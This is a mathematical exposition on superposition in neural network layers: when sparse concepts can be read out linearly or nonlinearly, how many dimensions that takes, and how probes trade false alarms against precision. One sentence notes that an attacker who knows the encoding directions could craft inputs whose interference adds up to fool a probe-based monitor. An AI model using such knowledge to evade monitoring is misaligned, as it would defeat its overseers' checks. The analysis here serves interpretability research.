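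A fixed readout has to be a compromise between the three readout directions in the table. The choice with the smallest worst-case error is b = (2/3, 0). It returns 1/3 for the concept vector (1, 1, 0), where the correct value is 1, and −2/3 for (0, 1, 1), where the correct value is 0. Adding a constant of 1/3 to the readout reduces the largest error from 2/3 to 1/3. For comparison, a decoder that ignores the activations and always outputs 1/2 has a largest error of 1/2.

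### The kinked boundary

Now suppose that we only want to know whether z_1 is above 0.5. In concept space the boundary is the flat surface z_1 = 0.5. In activation space it is

y_1 + |y_2|/√3 = 0.5,

which consists of two straight segments. One runs from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.87) and the other from (0.5, 0) to (0, −0.87), and they meet at an angle of 120°. In the diagram, O is the origin, the lines leading from it separate the three pieces, and the stars mark the boundary. Concept 1 is above 0.5 to the right of the stars.

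```
  w_2 +-----*-----+
     / \     *     \
    /   \     *     \
   /     \     *     \
  /       \     *     \
 /         \     *     \
+           O-----*-----+ w_1
 \         /     *     /
  \       /     *     /
   \     /     *     /
    \   /     *     /
     \ /     *     /
  w_3 +-----*-----+
```

In the room, z_1 is the height above the floor, and the boundary is a rail fixed halfway up both walls. The rail is level, but in the drawing it bends at the corner.

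Three inputs are enough to prove that no straight line can replace this boundary:

- z = (0.6, 1, 0) gives y = (0.1, 0.87), and z_1 is above 0.5.
- z = (0.6, 0, 1) gives y = (0.1, −0.87), and z_1 is above 0.5.
- z = (0.1, 0, 0) gives y = (0.1, 0), and z_1 is below 0.5.

The third activation vector is the midpoint of the first two. If a linear rule ⟨c, y⟩ > t accepts the first two, it also wrongly accepts the third, because the value of ⟨c, y⟩ at the midpoint is the average of two values above t. Every linear rule therefore misclassifies at least one of the three inputs.

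The same argument does not work in concept space, where the midpoint of the first two vectors is (0.6, 0.5, 0.5). Its z_1 is still 0.6, but three concepts are active, so it is not a possible input. W maps both this midpoint and (0.1, 0, 0) to (0.1, 0), because the two vectors differ by (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which lies in the kernel. In general, the midpoint of two k-sparse vectors can have up to 2k active concepts, and a different sparse vector may produce the same activations.

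A linear probe can still do quite well in this example. If the three pairs of concepts are equally common and the values are uniform between 0 and 1, the rule y_1 > 0.25 is right for 11 inputs out of 12, compared with 8 out of 12 for always answering "no". If the values can only be exactly 0 or 1, the only possible activations are the centre and the six corners of the hexagon, and the same rule detects concept 1 without error. So the kink matters only when concepts come in degrees, such as how positive a text's sentiment is, or how much of it is about dogs.

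The kink also prevents a single ReLU neuron in the next layer from switching on exactly when z_1 exceeds 0.5, because such a neuron switches on at a straight boundary. Two layers can recover z_1 exactly, since the first can compute ReLU(y_2) and ReLU(−y_2), which sum to |y_2|, and the second can apply the maximum with zero.

### When the activations lose the information

In the example so far, the inverse exists but is not linear, so a nonlinear decoder solves the problem. If concept values can be negative, no inverse exists. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) both have at most two active concepts, and both produce y = (0.5, 0.87). Concept 1 is above 0.5 in the first and absent in the second, so no function of y, linear or not, can classify concept 1 correctly for both.

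With nonnegative values, the piece for each pair of concepts covers only its own third of the plane. If negative values of any size are allowed, each piece covers the whole plane, so almost every activation vector has three explanations, one for each pair. A decoder can still pick the most probable explanation, and may usually be right if negative values are rare, but this requires information about how often each explanation occurs.

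Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out in a footnote that when concept vectors on opposite sides of the boundary share an activation vector y, the label is not a function of y, and they call the problem ill-posed. Their main text distinguishes this failure less clearly from a kinked inverse. There they attribute the nonlinear boundary to shared activation vectors, but the figure they refer to shows pieces that do not overlap. When a probe fails, a nonlinear decoder can help if the inverse exists but is kinked. If two permitted concept vectors share an activation vector, the information needed to tell them apart has to come from somewhere else, such as another layer.

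Klindt and colleagues mention a well-known difficulty with adding concepts together. A picture of a blue triangle and a red square contains the concepts blue, red, triangle and square, and so does a picture of a blue square and a red triangle. If these are the only concepts, both pictures have the same z, so even an invertible W gives them the same activations. Telling them apart requires further concepts, such as "blue triangle".

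### The uniqueness condition

For sparse vectors that may have either sign, there is an exact test for whether the activations determine the concept values. Different vectors with at most k active concepts always produce different activations if and only if

the kernel of W contains no nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero entries.

If two different k-sparse vectors z and z′ give the same activations, their difference is a nonzero kernel vector with at most 2k nonzero entries, because each contributes at most k. Conversely, suppose v is a nonzero kernel vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. These entries can be split into two groups of at most k. If a contains the first group and a′ contains the second with signs reversed, then v = a − a′, so a and a′ are different k-sparse vectors with Wa = Wa′.

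Equivalently, any 2k encoding directions must be linearly independent, which requires d ≥ 2k. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* states the same condition and requirement for a problem in biology.

Surprisingly, m does not appear in this requirement. Four dimensions are enough for any number of concepts if at most two are active. Give each concept a different number t_i and let

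w_i = (1, t_i, t_i², t_i³).

Any four of these directions are linearly independent, because otherwise a nonzero polynomial of degree at most three would be zero at four different points, which is impossible. So four activations determine which two concepts out of a million are active, and their values. But none of the concepts has an exact linear readout. Each w_i is a weighted sum of any four of the others, so it fails the previous section's test for a single concept.

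This encoding would be useless in practice. With a million values of t_i in a limited range, many encoding directions are almost parallel, and the slightest noise would make one concept look like another. Peng and colleagues therefore require a margin. For some fixed γ > 0, every concept vector v with at most 2k nonzero entries must satisfy

|Wv| ≥ γ|v|.

If two k-sparse vectors give the same activations, their difference v satisfies Wv = 0, so the inequality implies that v is zero. The margin γ also limits the effect of noise, because two k-sparse vectors a distance r apart must have activations at least γr apart. The inequality is one half of the restricted isometry property, which many guarantees for practical recovery algorithms rely on.

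The example with three concepts fails the uniqueness condition for k = 2, which excludes nonzero kernel vectors with up to four nonzero entries. Its encoding directions add up to zero, so the kernel consists of all multiples of (1, 1, 1), which has three nonzero entries. This vector is the difference between (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1), the two vectors that shared an activation vector above. If only one concept could be active at a time, the condition would exclude only nonzero kernel vectors with up to two nonzero entries, and the example would satisfy it even with negative values.

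### Why nonnegative values rescue the example

The condition is too strict when negative values are impossible. Let z and z′ be nonnegative vectors, each with at most k active concepts. An entry of z − z′ can be positive only where z is active, and negative only where z′ is active. So the difference has at most k positive entries and at most k negative ones. Conversely, a kernel vector of this kind gives two nonnegative k-sparse vectors with the same activations, namely its positive entries and its negative entries with the signs reversed. For nonnegative concepts, the exact condition is therefore that

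the kernel of W contains no nonzero vector with at most k positive and at most k negative entries.

Every nonzero multiple of (1, 1, 1) has three entries of the same sign. With k = 2, the three-concept example passes.

The limit on active concepts is still necessary. Adding (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to any nonnegative z gives another nonnegative vector with the same activations, and only the rule that at most two concepts are active excludes it. For some encodings, nonnegativity is enough. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) studies random matrices of zeros and ones whose numbers of rows and columns grow in proportion. With overwhelming probability, a nonnegative vector with few enough nonzero entries is the only nonnegative vector, sparse or not, that produces its activations, and the permitted number of nonzero entries grows in proportion to m. A matrix of zeros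 and ones has no nonzero kernel vector with only nonnegative entries, such as (1, 1, 1), unless some of its columns are zero, because positive numbers cannot cancel when they are added with weights of 0 and 1. The encoding directions in the three-concept example can cancel because they point to all sides of the origin.

Whether nonnegativity is realistic depends on the concept. "Is about dogs" has a natural zero and no obvious negative values. Sentiment can be positive or negative, but we could split it into two nonnegative concepts with encoding directions w and −w. The kernel then contains a vector with a 1 for each of the two concepts and zeros elsewhere. If k is 2 or more, a text with equal amounts of positive and negative sentiment has the same activations as a text with neither. The split therefore works only if the two concepts are never active together, the same condition that made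 the encoding y = z_1 − z_2 decodable in the first section.

### Whether the encoding directions are unique

All the conditions so far assume that W is known. Finding W from the activations alone is impossible without further assumptions. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues note, any invertible m × m matrix M gives y = (WM)(M⁻¹z), so the encoding directions WM with concept values M⁻¹z produce the same activations as W with z. Assuming that z is sparse helps because M⁻¹z usually has many more active concepts than z.

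Nonnegativity and sparsity together do not determine the encoding directions in the three-concept example. Reversing all three directions gives −w_1, −w_2 and −w_3, whose rhombi fill the same hexagon. Every activation vector therefore has a second description, also with values between 0 and 1 and at most two active concepts. For instance, w_1 = (−w_2) + (−w_3), so an input with only concept 1 active under the first description has concepts 2 and 3 active under the second. A line drawing of a cube is ambiguous in a similar way, because the same lines can show the inside corner of a room or the outside corner of a box. If all points of the hexagon are equally common, nothing in the activations favours one description over the other.

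Peng and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when both descriptions have the margin γ and the concepts are varied enough. Under these conditions, any alternative description with the same number of directions and the same limit k is identical to the original, apart from the order of the concepts. No alternative can have a smaller k, and one with fewer directions must allow at least 2k active concepts. They illustrate a related result, about sets of directions too small to cover every concept, with an everyday example of why combining concepts may not help. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might invent a single word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word meaning "without the pavement". They would still have two words, as they would with "tree" and "pavement", but describing a lone tree would take both words instead of one.

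"Varied enough" is a demanding requirement because every set of k concepts has to occur together, without any others, and with sufficiently varied values. Natural language doesn't meet it when one concept implies another. For example, every text about dogs is also about animals, so a set that includes "is about dogs" but not "is about animals" never occurs. Peng and colleagues treat such hierarchies in a separate theorem about approximate recovery, so exact uniqueness remains unproved for concepts related in this way.

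## Dimensions needed for a linear readout that never fails

When m exceeds d, no linear map recovers all concepts exactly, so Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions an approximate readout needs. They restrict concept values to the range from −1 to 1 and require that

|⟨b_i, Wz⟩ − z_i| < ε for every concept i and every z with at most k active concepts.

Without a limit on the values in z, the error could exceed any tolerance, because doubling z also doubles the error. Only tolerances ε up to 1 matter, since a readout that always returns 0 is never off by more than 1.

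Their main result is that order k² log m dimensions are enough, where "order" means up to a constant factor that may depend on ε. At least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions are necessary, whichever encoding and readout directions we choose. Nonlinear decoders need only order k log(m/k) dimensions, as a later section explains, so a linear readout needs roughly k times as many.

### Signal and interference

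As the first section showed, the reading of concept i is the signal z_i ⟨b_i, w_i⟩ plus interference, the sum of z_j ⟨b_i, w_j⟩ over all other concepts j. An input may contain any k concepts, each with value 1 or −1, so the error is largest when the input contains the k concepts that disturb the reading most, with signs that make their contributions add up. The requirement therefore holds exactly when the k largest absolute values in each row of BᵀW − I sum to less than ε.

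For k = 100 and ε = 0.5, a readout direction can overlap by 0.004 with the encoding direction of every other concept, because any hundred of these overlaps sum to 0.4, which is less than ε. A single overlap of 0.4 is also acceptable if the rest are zero. A hundred overlaps of 0.006 are not, because they sum to 0.6.

A linear readout needs b_i to be nearly orthogonal to w_j for j ≠ i. This condition does not involve the inner products ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ between encoding directions, although people often say that superposition requires those directions to be nearly orthogonal.

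With k = 1, the condition is that every entry of BᵀW lies within ε of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the 1970s and found that order log m dimensions are both sufficient and necessary, as Malykhin (2024) summarises in *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix*. For an error of at most 1/3, a volume argument shows that d dimensions can hold at most 6^d concepts, so a million concepts need at least 8 dimensions. The factor of about k² in Garg and colleagues' bounds comes from interference that adds up over several active concepts.

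### Why order k² log m is enough

The proof uses the simplest readout, b_i = w_i. If every encoding direction has length 1, the signal is exactly z_i and interference is the only error. If all overlaps between different encoding directions are smaller than ε/k, each interfering concept adds an error of less than ε/k. At most k concepts interfere, so the total error stays below ε. Garg and colleagues show that m directions with such small overlaps fit into d dimensions by choosing them at random.

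1. Set each entry of W to 1/√d or −1/√d by a fair coin flip. Every w_i then has length 1, because it has d entries whose squares are 1/d.
2. For two different concepts, ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ is a sum of d terms, each equal to 1/d or −1/d with equal probability. Most of these terms cancel, and the sum is typically about 1/√d in size.
3. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms can stray from its average. Here it shows that the probability of an overlap of size μ or more is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2).
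4. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of concepts. The probability that at least one pair has too large an overlap is at most the sum of the probabilities for the single pairs (the union bound), which is less than m² exp(−dμ²/2).
5. Setting μ = ε/k and requiring this probability to be at most δ gives

d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

For fixed ε and δ, this is of order k² log m. The failure probability δ is over the random choice of W, not over the inputs. If a random W has small enough overlaps, its readout works on every input with at most k active concepts. If δ is below 1, at least one such W exists.

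Since m appears only inside a logarithm, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues see this as theoretical support for the idea that networks use superposition. But the exponent is dε²/(4k²), so the capacity falls steeply as more concepts are active at once. In 4,096 dimensions with ε = 0.5, the proof guarantees room for 2.3 trillion concepts if at most 3 are active at once, 28,000 if at most 5 are, and about 1,200 if at most 6 are. The last figure is lower than the 4,096 concepts that orthogonal directions would accommodate without interference.

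### Why far fewer are not enough

The proof of the lower bound has to work with the matrix BᵀW, whose entries are the overlaps ⟨b_i, w_j⟩. Showing that too many directions in too few dimensions must include some that nearly coincide is enough when b_i = w_i, but not in general, because encoding directions may nearly coincide as long as the readout directions avoid the interference.

Exact readout failed in the previous section because the rank of BᵀW (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d, while the identity matrix has rank m. Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, shows how far the rank can fall when small errors are permitted. Take an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries at most η in size, where η lies between 1/√n and ½. Its rank is at least

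c log n / (η² log(1/η)),

where c is a fixed positive constant whose value he does not state.

His proof starts from a simpler inequality:

rank ≥ (sum of the diagonal entries)² / (sum of the squares of all entries).

The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, and their squares add up to the sum of all its squared entries. If only d eigenvalues are nonzero, the sum of their squares is smallest when those d are equal, so it is at least (sum of the diagonal)²/d. The same bound holds without symmetry, because the sum of the diagonal is never more than the sum of the singular values. If an n × n matrix has ones on the diagonal and its other entries are at most η in absolute value, its rank is therefore at least n/(1 + (n − 1)η²).

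This bound never exceeds 1/η², however large n is. To get a bound that grows with n, Alon raises every entry of the matrix to a power p. The diagonal entries stay at 1 and the others shrink to at most η^p. The rank can increase, but only up to a limit that depends on d and p. He then applies the simple inequality to a suitably large part of the new matrix. That part must have large rank, so d must also be large, and a good choice of p produces the extra factor of log n.

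Garg and colleagues argue by contradiction, assuming that a readout never fails even though d is too small. When concept i is active alone with value 1, its reading must be within ε of 1, so ⟨b_i, w_i⟩ is greater than 1 − ε. Dividing each row of BᵀW by its diagonal entry gives a matrix with ones on the diagonal, to which Alon's bound applies. Applying the bound to the whole matrix would only prove that some pair of concepts has an overlap of at least ε/k, and one such pair is not enough to make the readout fail.

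They therefore apply the bound to the submatrix for every set of r = m/(4k + 1) concepts. If d is smaller than a certain constant times (k²/log k) log(m/k), every such set includes at least one pair of concepts with an overlap of at least ε/k, which is enough for them to interfere noticeably.

Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, now gives a lower bound on the number of large overlaps. Consider a graph with one point for each concept, where two points are connected if either concept's readout has a large overlap with the other's encoding direction. Any r points then include at least one connected pair, so by the theorem the graph has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 connections. (The graph with the fewest connections has r − 1 groups of nearly equal size, with all points connected within each group and none connected between groups.) Each connection corresponds to at least one large entry of BᵀW,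 so the average row has at least m/(2r) − ½ = 2k large entries, and some row i has at least 2k.

By the pigeonhole principle, at least k of these 2k overlaps have the same sign. Consider the input in which those k concepts are active with value 1 and concept i is absent. The correct reading of concept i is 0, but the interference reaches k × ε/k = ε. The readout therefore fails, which contradicts the assumption. Since all active values in the argument are 1, the bound also applies to concepts that cannot be negative.

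Malykhin sketches the same use of Turán's theorem in a closing remark. His main theorem, proved by other means, shows that interference must be widespread when d is close to its lower limit. If d is at most a constant multiple of log m and every entry of BᵀW is within 1/3 of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix, then a fixed fraction of all pairs of concepts have overlaps of order 1/√d or more.

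### Binary concepts and activation functions

If a concept is either present or absent, ⟨b_i, y⟩ only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold t_i to detect it. The random construction with ε below ½ achieves this with t_i = ½. Garg and colleagues prove that detecting all m concepts without error still requires on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions.

The proof is similar. Rescale each readout so that ⟨b_i, w_i⟩ = 1, which changes the threshold but not the decisions. The threshold must now lie between 0 and 1, because an input with no active concepts gives a reading of 0 and concept i alone gives 1. If d is too small, some row has 2k overlaps larger than 1/(k − 1) in size, and k of them have the same sign. If they are positive, activating all k without concept i pushes the reading above 1 and causes a false alarm. If they are negative, activating k − 1 of them together with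 concept i pushes the reading below 0, and the detector misses the concept. (Garg and colleagues spell out only the false alarm, using overlaps above 1/k. The slightly larger overlaps needed for the other case do not change the order of the bound.)

A neuron in the next layer adds a constant, called a bias, to a weighted sum of the activations and passes the result through an activation function such as the ReLU. If the activation function never decreases, a larger weighted sum never gives a smaller output. So if the neuron's output is positive exactly when a concept is present, comparing the weighted sum with a threshold detects the concept equally well. Adding a bias and a ReLU therefore does not lower the order of growth of the required number of dimensions.

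For example, in the encoding y = z_1 − z_2 from the first section, the ReLU estimated the first concept's value more accurately than any linear readout, but it did not detect the concept in any case that a simple threshold would have missed.

The corollary also covers the encoder of a basic sparse autoencoder, because that encoder is one linear layer followed by a ReLU. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, concludes that standard sparse autoencoders are limited to linear decoding in this sense. The corollary does not cover decoders that combine several neurons, such as the two-layer decoder in the previous section that computed |y_2| from two ReLUs. Garg and colleagues leave the capacity of two-layer decoders open.

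### Nearly parallel encoding directions

Two propositions in the same paper describe how the directions can be arranged. According to the first, order k² log m dimensions are enough even if we require all encoding directions to be almost parallel to one another, all readout directions to be almost parallel to one another, and each concept's readout direction to be almost orthogonal to its encoding direction.

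To construct it, start with nearly orthogonal directions c_1, …, c_m of length 1 and two further directions p and q, which are nearly orthogonal to them and to each other. Then let

w_i = c_i + λp and b_i = c_i + λq.

Since p and q are nearly orthogonal, the large parts of b_i and w_j contribute almost nothing to their inner product. What remains is close to ⟨c_i, c_j⟩, which is 1 for i = j and small otherwise. A small case with λ = 3 makes this exact:

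| | Encoding direction | Readout direction |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Concept 2 | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

Each readout direction has an inner product of 1 with its own concept's encoding direction and 0 with the other's, so both concepts are perfectly accessible. Yet the two encoding directions are about 26° apart (cosine 0.9), and each concept's encoding and readout directions are about 84° apart. Increasing λ shrinks the first angle and widens the second.

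The angles between encoding directions therefore cannot by themselves show whether concepts are linearly accessible. Two unrelated concepts may still be easy to read separately even if their directions have a cosine of 0.9.

The second proposition shows that this freedom depends on long vectors. If no encoding or readout direction is longer than γ, the cosine of the angle between w_i and b_i is at least (1 − ε)/γ². In the table, every vector has length √10 and the readout is exact, so the bound is 1/10, which equals the cosine in the example. Like the long readouts in the second section, these long vectors increase sensitivity to noise.

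When all vectors have length 1, w_i and b_i converge as ε approaches zero, and the directions of different concepts become orthogonal. The constraint is looser at larger tolerances. At ε = 0.1, b_i for these vectors lies within 26° of w_i and at least 84° from every other encoding direction, so any two encoding directions are at least 58° apart. At ε = 0.5, both limits are 60°, so the same argument guarantees no separation.

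### A million concepts with a hundred active

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the number of dimensions needed for linear and nonlinear recovery when at most k = 100 of m = 10⁶ concepts are active. They give about 20,000 for linear recovery and about 920 for nonlinear recovery. They conclude that a typical layer with 4,096 dimensions is much too narrow for linear recovery, though easily wide enough for nonlinear recovery.

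Both figures come from formulas that hold only up to a constant factor, which is set to one here. For linear readout, (100²/ln 100) × ln 10⁴ is 20,000, and for nonlinear recovery, 100 × ln 10⁴ is about 920. With logarithms to base 2, the nonlinear figure would be about 1,330. The formulas also omit the tolerance ε, although the number of dimensions in both of Garg and colleagues' proofs depends heavily on it.

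Their lower-bound theorem does not formally cover this case either. It requires ε to be greater than √5 × k^1.5/√m, which is 2.24 here, and always answering 0 would give a smaller error than that. At ε = 0.5 and k = 100, the theorem would need m to be above 20 million. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction unimportant because they have in mind k of order log m, and ln 10⁶ is only about 14. The theorem on binary concepts is similarly limited. It is stated for k below √m, but the way its proof applies Alon's bound requires m to be above roughly 4k³, or 4 million.

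The formula from the random construction has explicit constants. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, it gives

d = (2 × 100²/0.5²)(2 ln 10⁶ + ln 100) ≈ 2.6 million.

This is more than m, so for these numbers the construction gives no superposition. A million dimensions would be enough to give every concept its own orthogonal direction, without interference.

Part of the excess comes from the proof, which treats every overlap as if it were as large as the largest one. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the total interference gives a tighter bound. For a given concept and a given choice of k = 100 others with signs, the interference is a sum of 100d random terms of size 1/d, and it reaches ε with probability at most exp(−dε²/(2k)). Summing this probability over all possible choices lowers the requirement to about 884,000 dimensions, still close to one per concept.

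The simple inequality in Alon's proof gives a lower bound that also has no unknown constants. In each row of BᵀW, the 100 largest overlaps with other concepts sum to less than 0.5, so all remaining overlaps are below 0.005. Their squares add up to at most about 10⁶ × 0.005² = 25 per row, and the diagonal entry adds 1. The rank is therefore at least (10⁶)²/(26 × 10⁶), or about 38,500. If the signals ⟨b_i, w_i⟩ can differ from 1, the bound falls only to about 38,100. The true minimum is thus between 38,000 and 884,000 dimensions, and the often-quoted 20,000 is too low.

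The table repeats these calculations for other numbers of active concepts, always with a million concepts, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01.

| Active concepts k | Enough (overlaps below ε/k) | Enough (whole interference) | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,300 | 1,400 | 25 |
| 5 | 6,400 | 3,400 | 80 |
| 10 | 26,000 | 12,000 | 360 |
| 33 | 281,000 | 109,000 | 4,200 |
| 100 | 2.6 million | 884,000 | 38,000 |

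A layer 4,096 wide can therefore give a million concepts a linear readout that never fails if at most 5 are active at once, but not if 33 or more may be active, however training arranges the encoding directions. These arguments don't settle the cases from 6 to 32. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' conclusion about linear readout at k = 100 is right, although the figure they base it on is not a valid bound.

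Even if the concepts are binary, the same inequality shows that detecting all million of them without error at k = 100 takes at least 9,600 dimensions, more than the layer's 4,096. Giving up on some of the concepts helps little. Applied to a subset of them, the inequality shows that at most 5,120 concepts can have readouts with errors below 0.5 on every input, which is only a quarter more than the number of dimensions.

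Useful probes are still possible despite these results, because a monitor for one concept needs only one good readout direction. As Garg and colleagues point out, the next layer of the network computes only as many weighted sums as it has neurons. It therefore could not read a million concepts at once even if they were all accessible. The figures of 10⁶ concepts and 100 active at once are illustrative. If a typical input to a real model activates 5 concepts at a given layer instead of 100, the conclusion about that layer changes completely.

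The readout must also be correct for every possible set of active concepts, and there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 concepts out of a million. With random encoding directions in 4,096 dimensions and b_i = w_i, the 100 largest overlaps for a given concept add up to about 6.5, so for some input the readout gives an absent concept about six times its maximum value. But that input combines the 100 concepts that interfere most with the one being read, and few of these combinations are likely to occur in any text. Vompa proves that if the set of active concepts is fixed before the directions are drawn at random, order k log m dimensions are enough with high probability.

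## Linear readout that works on most inputs

A linear readout that never fails needs a number of dimensions that grows almost quadratically with k, the number of active concepts, because of a small minority of inputs. In the proof by Garg and colleagues, the k active concepts in these inputs all shift one reading in the same direction. If half of the shifts were positive and half negative, they would largely cancel.

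On a typical input, the interference terms have mixed signs. Suppose the encoding directions are random unit vectors, each readout direction b_i equals w_i, and k concepts are active with value 1. Each overlap ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ then has mean 0 and variance 1/d, as for the coin-flip directions in the previous section. Interference with an absent concept is a sum of k independent overlaps, so its variance is k/d and its standard deviation is √(k/d).

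If k overlaps of typical size 1/√d all had the same sign, they would sum to about k/√d, which is √k times the typical sum of √(k/d) for random signs. To keep the sum below a fixed tolerance, d would then have to grow with k² rather than in proportion to k. For k = 100 and d = 4,096, the sum is about 1.56 when the signs all match and typically about 0.16 when they are random.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) derives the exact distribution of the readings when the directions have random, normally distributed entries and a random set of k binary concepts is active. For a given activation vector y, the readings of all absent concepts are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation |y|/√d, which is again about √(k/d) because |y| is close to √k. The readings of active concepts have almost the same spread around a value close to 1. An unusually long y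 makes all readings noisier, but with thousands of dimensions the length of y typically varies by only about 1%.

### A guarantee for one set of active concepts

Vompa's theorem turns this cancellation into a guarantee. First fix a support of at most k concepts. Then draw the m encoding directions independently and uniformly from all vectors of length 1, and let the active concepts have any values between −1 and 1 that do not depend on the directions. With b_i = w_i and no noise, all m readings are within ε of the correct values with probability at least 1 − δ if

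d ≥ 2k ln(2m/δ)/ε².

For k = 100, m = 10⁶, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 15,300 dimensions.

Vompa's proof uses almost the same calculation as the previous section's estimate that 884,000 dimensions are enough for a readout that never fails. Both results have the form d = (2k/ε²) × L, where L = log(N/δ) and N is the number of cases to rule out. For a fixed support, the cases are the two signs of error for each of the m concepts, and L is about 19. For a readout that never fails, the cases also include every choice of 100 active concepts and their signs, and L is about 1,105. This adds a second factor of k to d, because the logarithm of the number of supports grows roughly in proportion to k.

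Any readout that never fails needs at least 38,000 dimensions, well above 15,300, so the difference is not just a matter of proof technique. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, Vompa's formula covers up to 26 active concepts out of a million, while the guarantee that holds on every input covers 5.

Noise in the activations reduces how much interference the readout can tolerate. If the noise is independent of the interference, their variances add, so the readout can tolerate more noise on inputs with fewer active concepts.

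Vompa also simulated random directions, with k from 2 to 24, m from 512 to 4,096 and d from 64 to 512, running 40,000 trials for each combination. He compared the measured failure rates with a prediction that treats interference as normally distributed, and the two converged as failures became rare. He used only settings with at least 100 failures, so the comparison doesn't cover failure rates below 0.25%. The close match supports the approximation for random directions, which the theorem assumes, but is not evidence about trained networks.

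### One dictionary for every input

For any given support, the guarantee is that most random choices of W work. A trained network, however, uses a single W for all inputs. The guarantee does not imply that any single W works for every support, and with 15,300 dimensions none does.

A weaker guarantee still holds for a single W: when δ is small, most choices of W work on most inputs, provided the inputs come from a distribution that doesn't depend on W. Each input fails for at most a share δ of the possible choices of W, so at most a share δ of all pairs of a W and an input fail. Therefore, at most a share √δ of the choices fail on more than a share √δ of inputs. For δ = 0.01, at least 90% of the choices work on at least 90% of inputs. This guarantee is modest, but the required number of dimensions depends on δ only through a logarithm. Lowering δ to 10⁻⁶ raises both figures to 99.9% and the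 required number of dimensions to only about 22,700.

Training breaks two of the assumptions. Vompa acknowledges that the directions need not be spread uniformly, and he calls the connection between his results and language models speculative. Training also adjusts W to the inputs, so W is no longer independent of which concepts occur together. This could reduce interference, for example by separating the directions of concepts that often appear in the same text, or increase it.

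For a trained network, the randomness has to come from the inputs instead of the directions. If the concepts vary independently, the variance of the interference with concept i is

the sum over all other concepts j of Var(z_j) ⟨b_i, w_j⟩².

An overlap with a common concept matters more than an equally large overlap with a rare one. A network could keep its typical interference below √(k/d) by giving the smallest overlaps to the concepts that vary most. The average interference matters less, since a probe can subtract it as a constant.

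None of this applies to inputs chosen to fool a monitor. An attacker who knows the encoding directions can look for combinations of concepts whose interference adds up, so the worst-case results apply instead.

### Illustration: a million probes on one layer

In a hypothetical example, a layer with d = 4,096 dimensions encodes a million concepts in random directions. On each input, a random set of 100 concepts is active with value 1, so each concept is active on 1 input in 10,000. The probe for concept i classifies it as present if ⟨w_i, y⟩ exceeds 0.5.

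The standard deviation of the interference is √(100/4,096) = 0.156. An absent concept has an average reading of 0, which is 3.2 standard deviations below the threshold. If the readings are normally distributed, the probe falsely detects an absent concept about 0.07% of the time. An active concept has an average reading of 1, which is the same distance above the threshold, so the probe misses it about as rarely.

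Researchers often test a probe on equal numbers of inputs with and without the concept. On such a balanced test, this probe is right 99.9% of the time. But if we read all one million concepts on a single input, the 999,900 absent ones produce nearly 700 false alarms, alongside 100 correct detections.

A single probe has the same problem when it runs on many inputs. Its concept is active on about 100 of a million inputs, and the probe detects nearly all of those, but it also raises nearly 700 false alarms on the rest. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is therefore only about 13%.

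Much of this is due to the threshold. A threshold halfway between 0 and 1 treats the two kinds of error equally, although absent concepts outnumber active ones by 9,999 to 1. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold to 0.65.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Absent concepts reported as present | 0.07% | 0.0016% |
| Active concepts missed | 0.07% | 1.2% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 99.9% | 99.4% |
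| False alarms per input, all concepts | 687 | 16 |
| Precision | 13% | 86% |

The higher threshold makes the probe far more useful, but a researcher who chose by balanced accuracy would reject it because it does slightly worse on the balanced test.

Li and colleagues calculate how many dimensions random directions need for every decision on a typical input to be correct, in the limit of large k and m. For detecting single concepts with the numbers in the illustration, their formula gives about 11,000 dimensions at a threshold of 0.5 and about 6,900 at the best threshold, which is about 0.63. With 4,096 dimensions and the better threshold in the table, each probe is right on almost all inputs, but some probes still give false alarms on practically every input.

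The number of errors can also be misleading when later neurons combine several concepts. Li and colleagues study a layer that detects every pair of concepts that are active together. An unusually high reading for concept i can cause errors in many of the pairs that include i, so a few inputs can account for most of the errors. When k is much smaller than m, bringing the expected number of errors close to zero takes about twice as many dimensions as making it very likely that an input has no errors.

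### Why a good detector can explain almost no variance

Another common way to score a linear readout is the share of a concept's variance it explains. If the concepts are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this share averages at most d/m over all concepts, whichever directions the network and the readout use.

To see why, measure all concept values as deviations from their averages and call their common variance σ². Any linear readout of y is a weighted sum of the concept values, because ⟨b_i, Wz⟩ = ⟨Wᵀb_i, z⟩. A perfect readout of concept i would have the weights e_i, with a 1 for concept i and zeros elsewhere. Since the concepts are uncorrelated, the mean squared error is

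σ² |Wᵀb_i − e_i|².

The weights Wᵀb_i lie in the row space of W, which has at most d of the m dimensions of concept space. Let P be the matrix that projects onto this row space. The closest available weights to e_i are Pe_i, and their squared distance from e_i is 1 − P_ii. The best readout of concept i therefore explains a share P_ii of its variance. The diagonal entries of a projection matrix add up to its rank, which is at most d here, so the average share over the m concepts is at most d/m.

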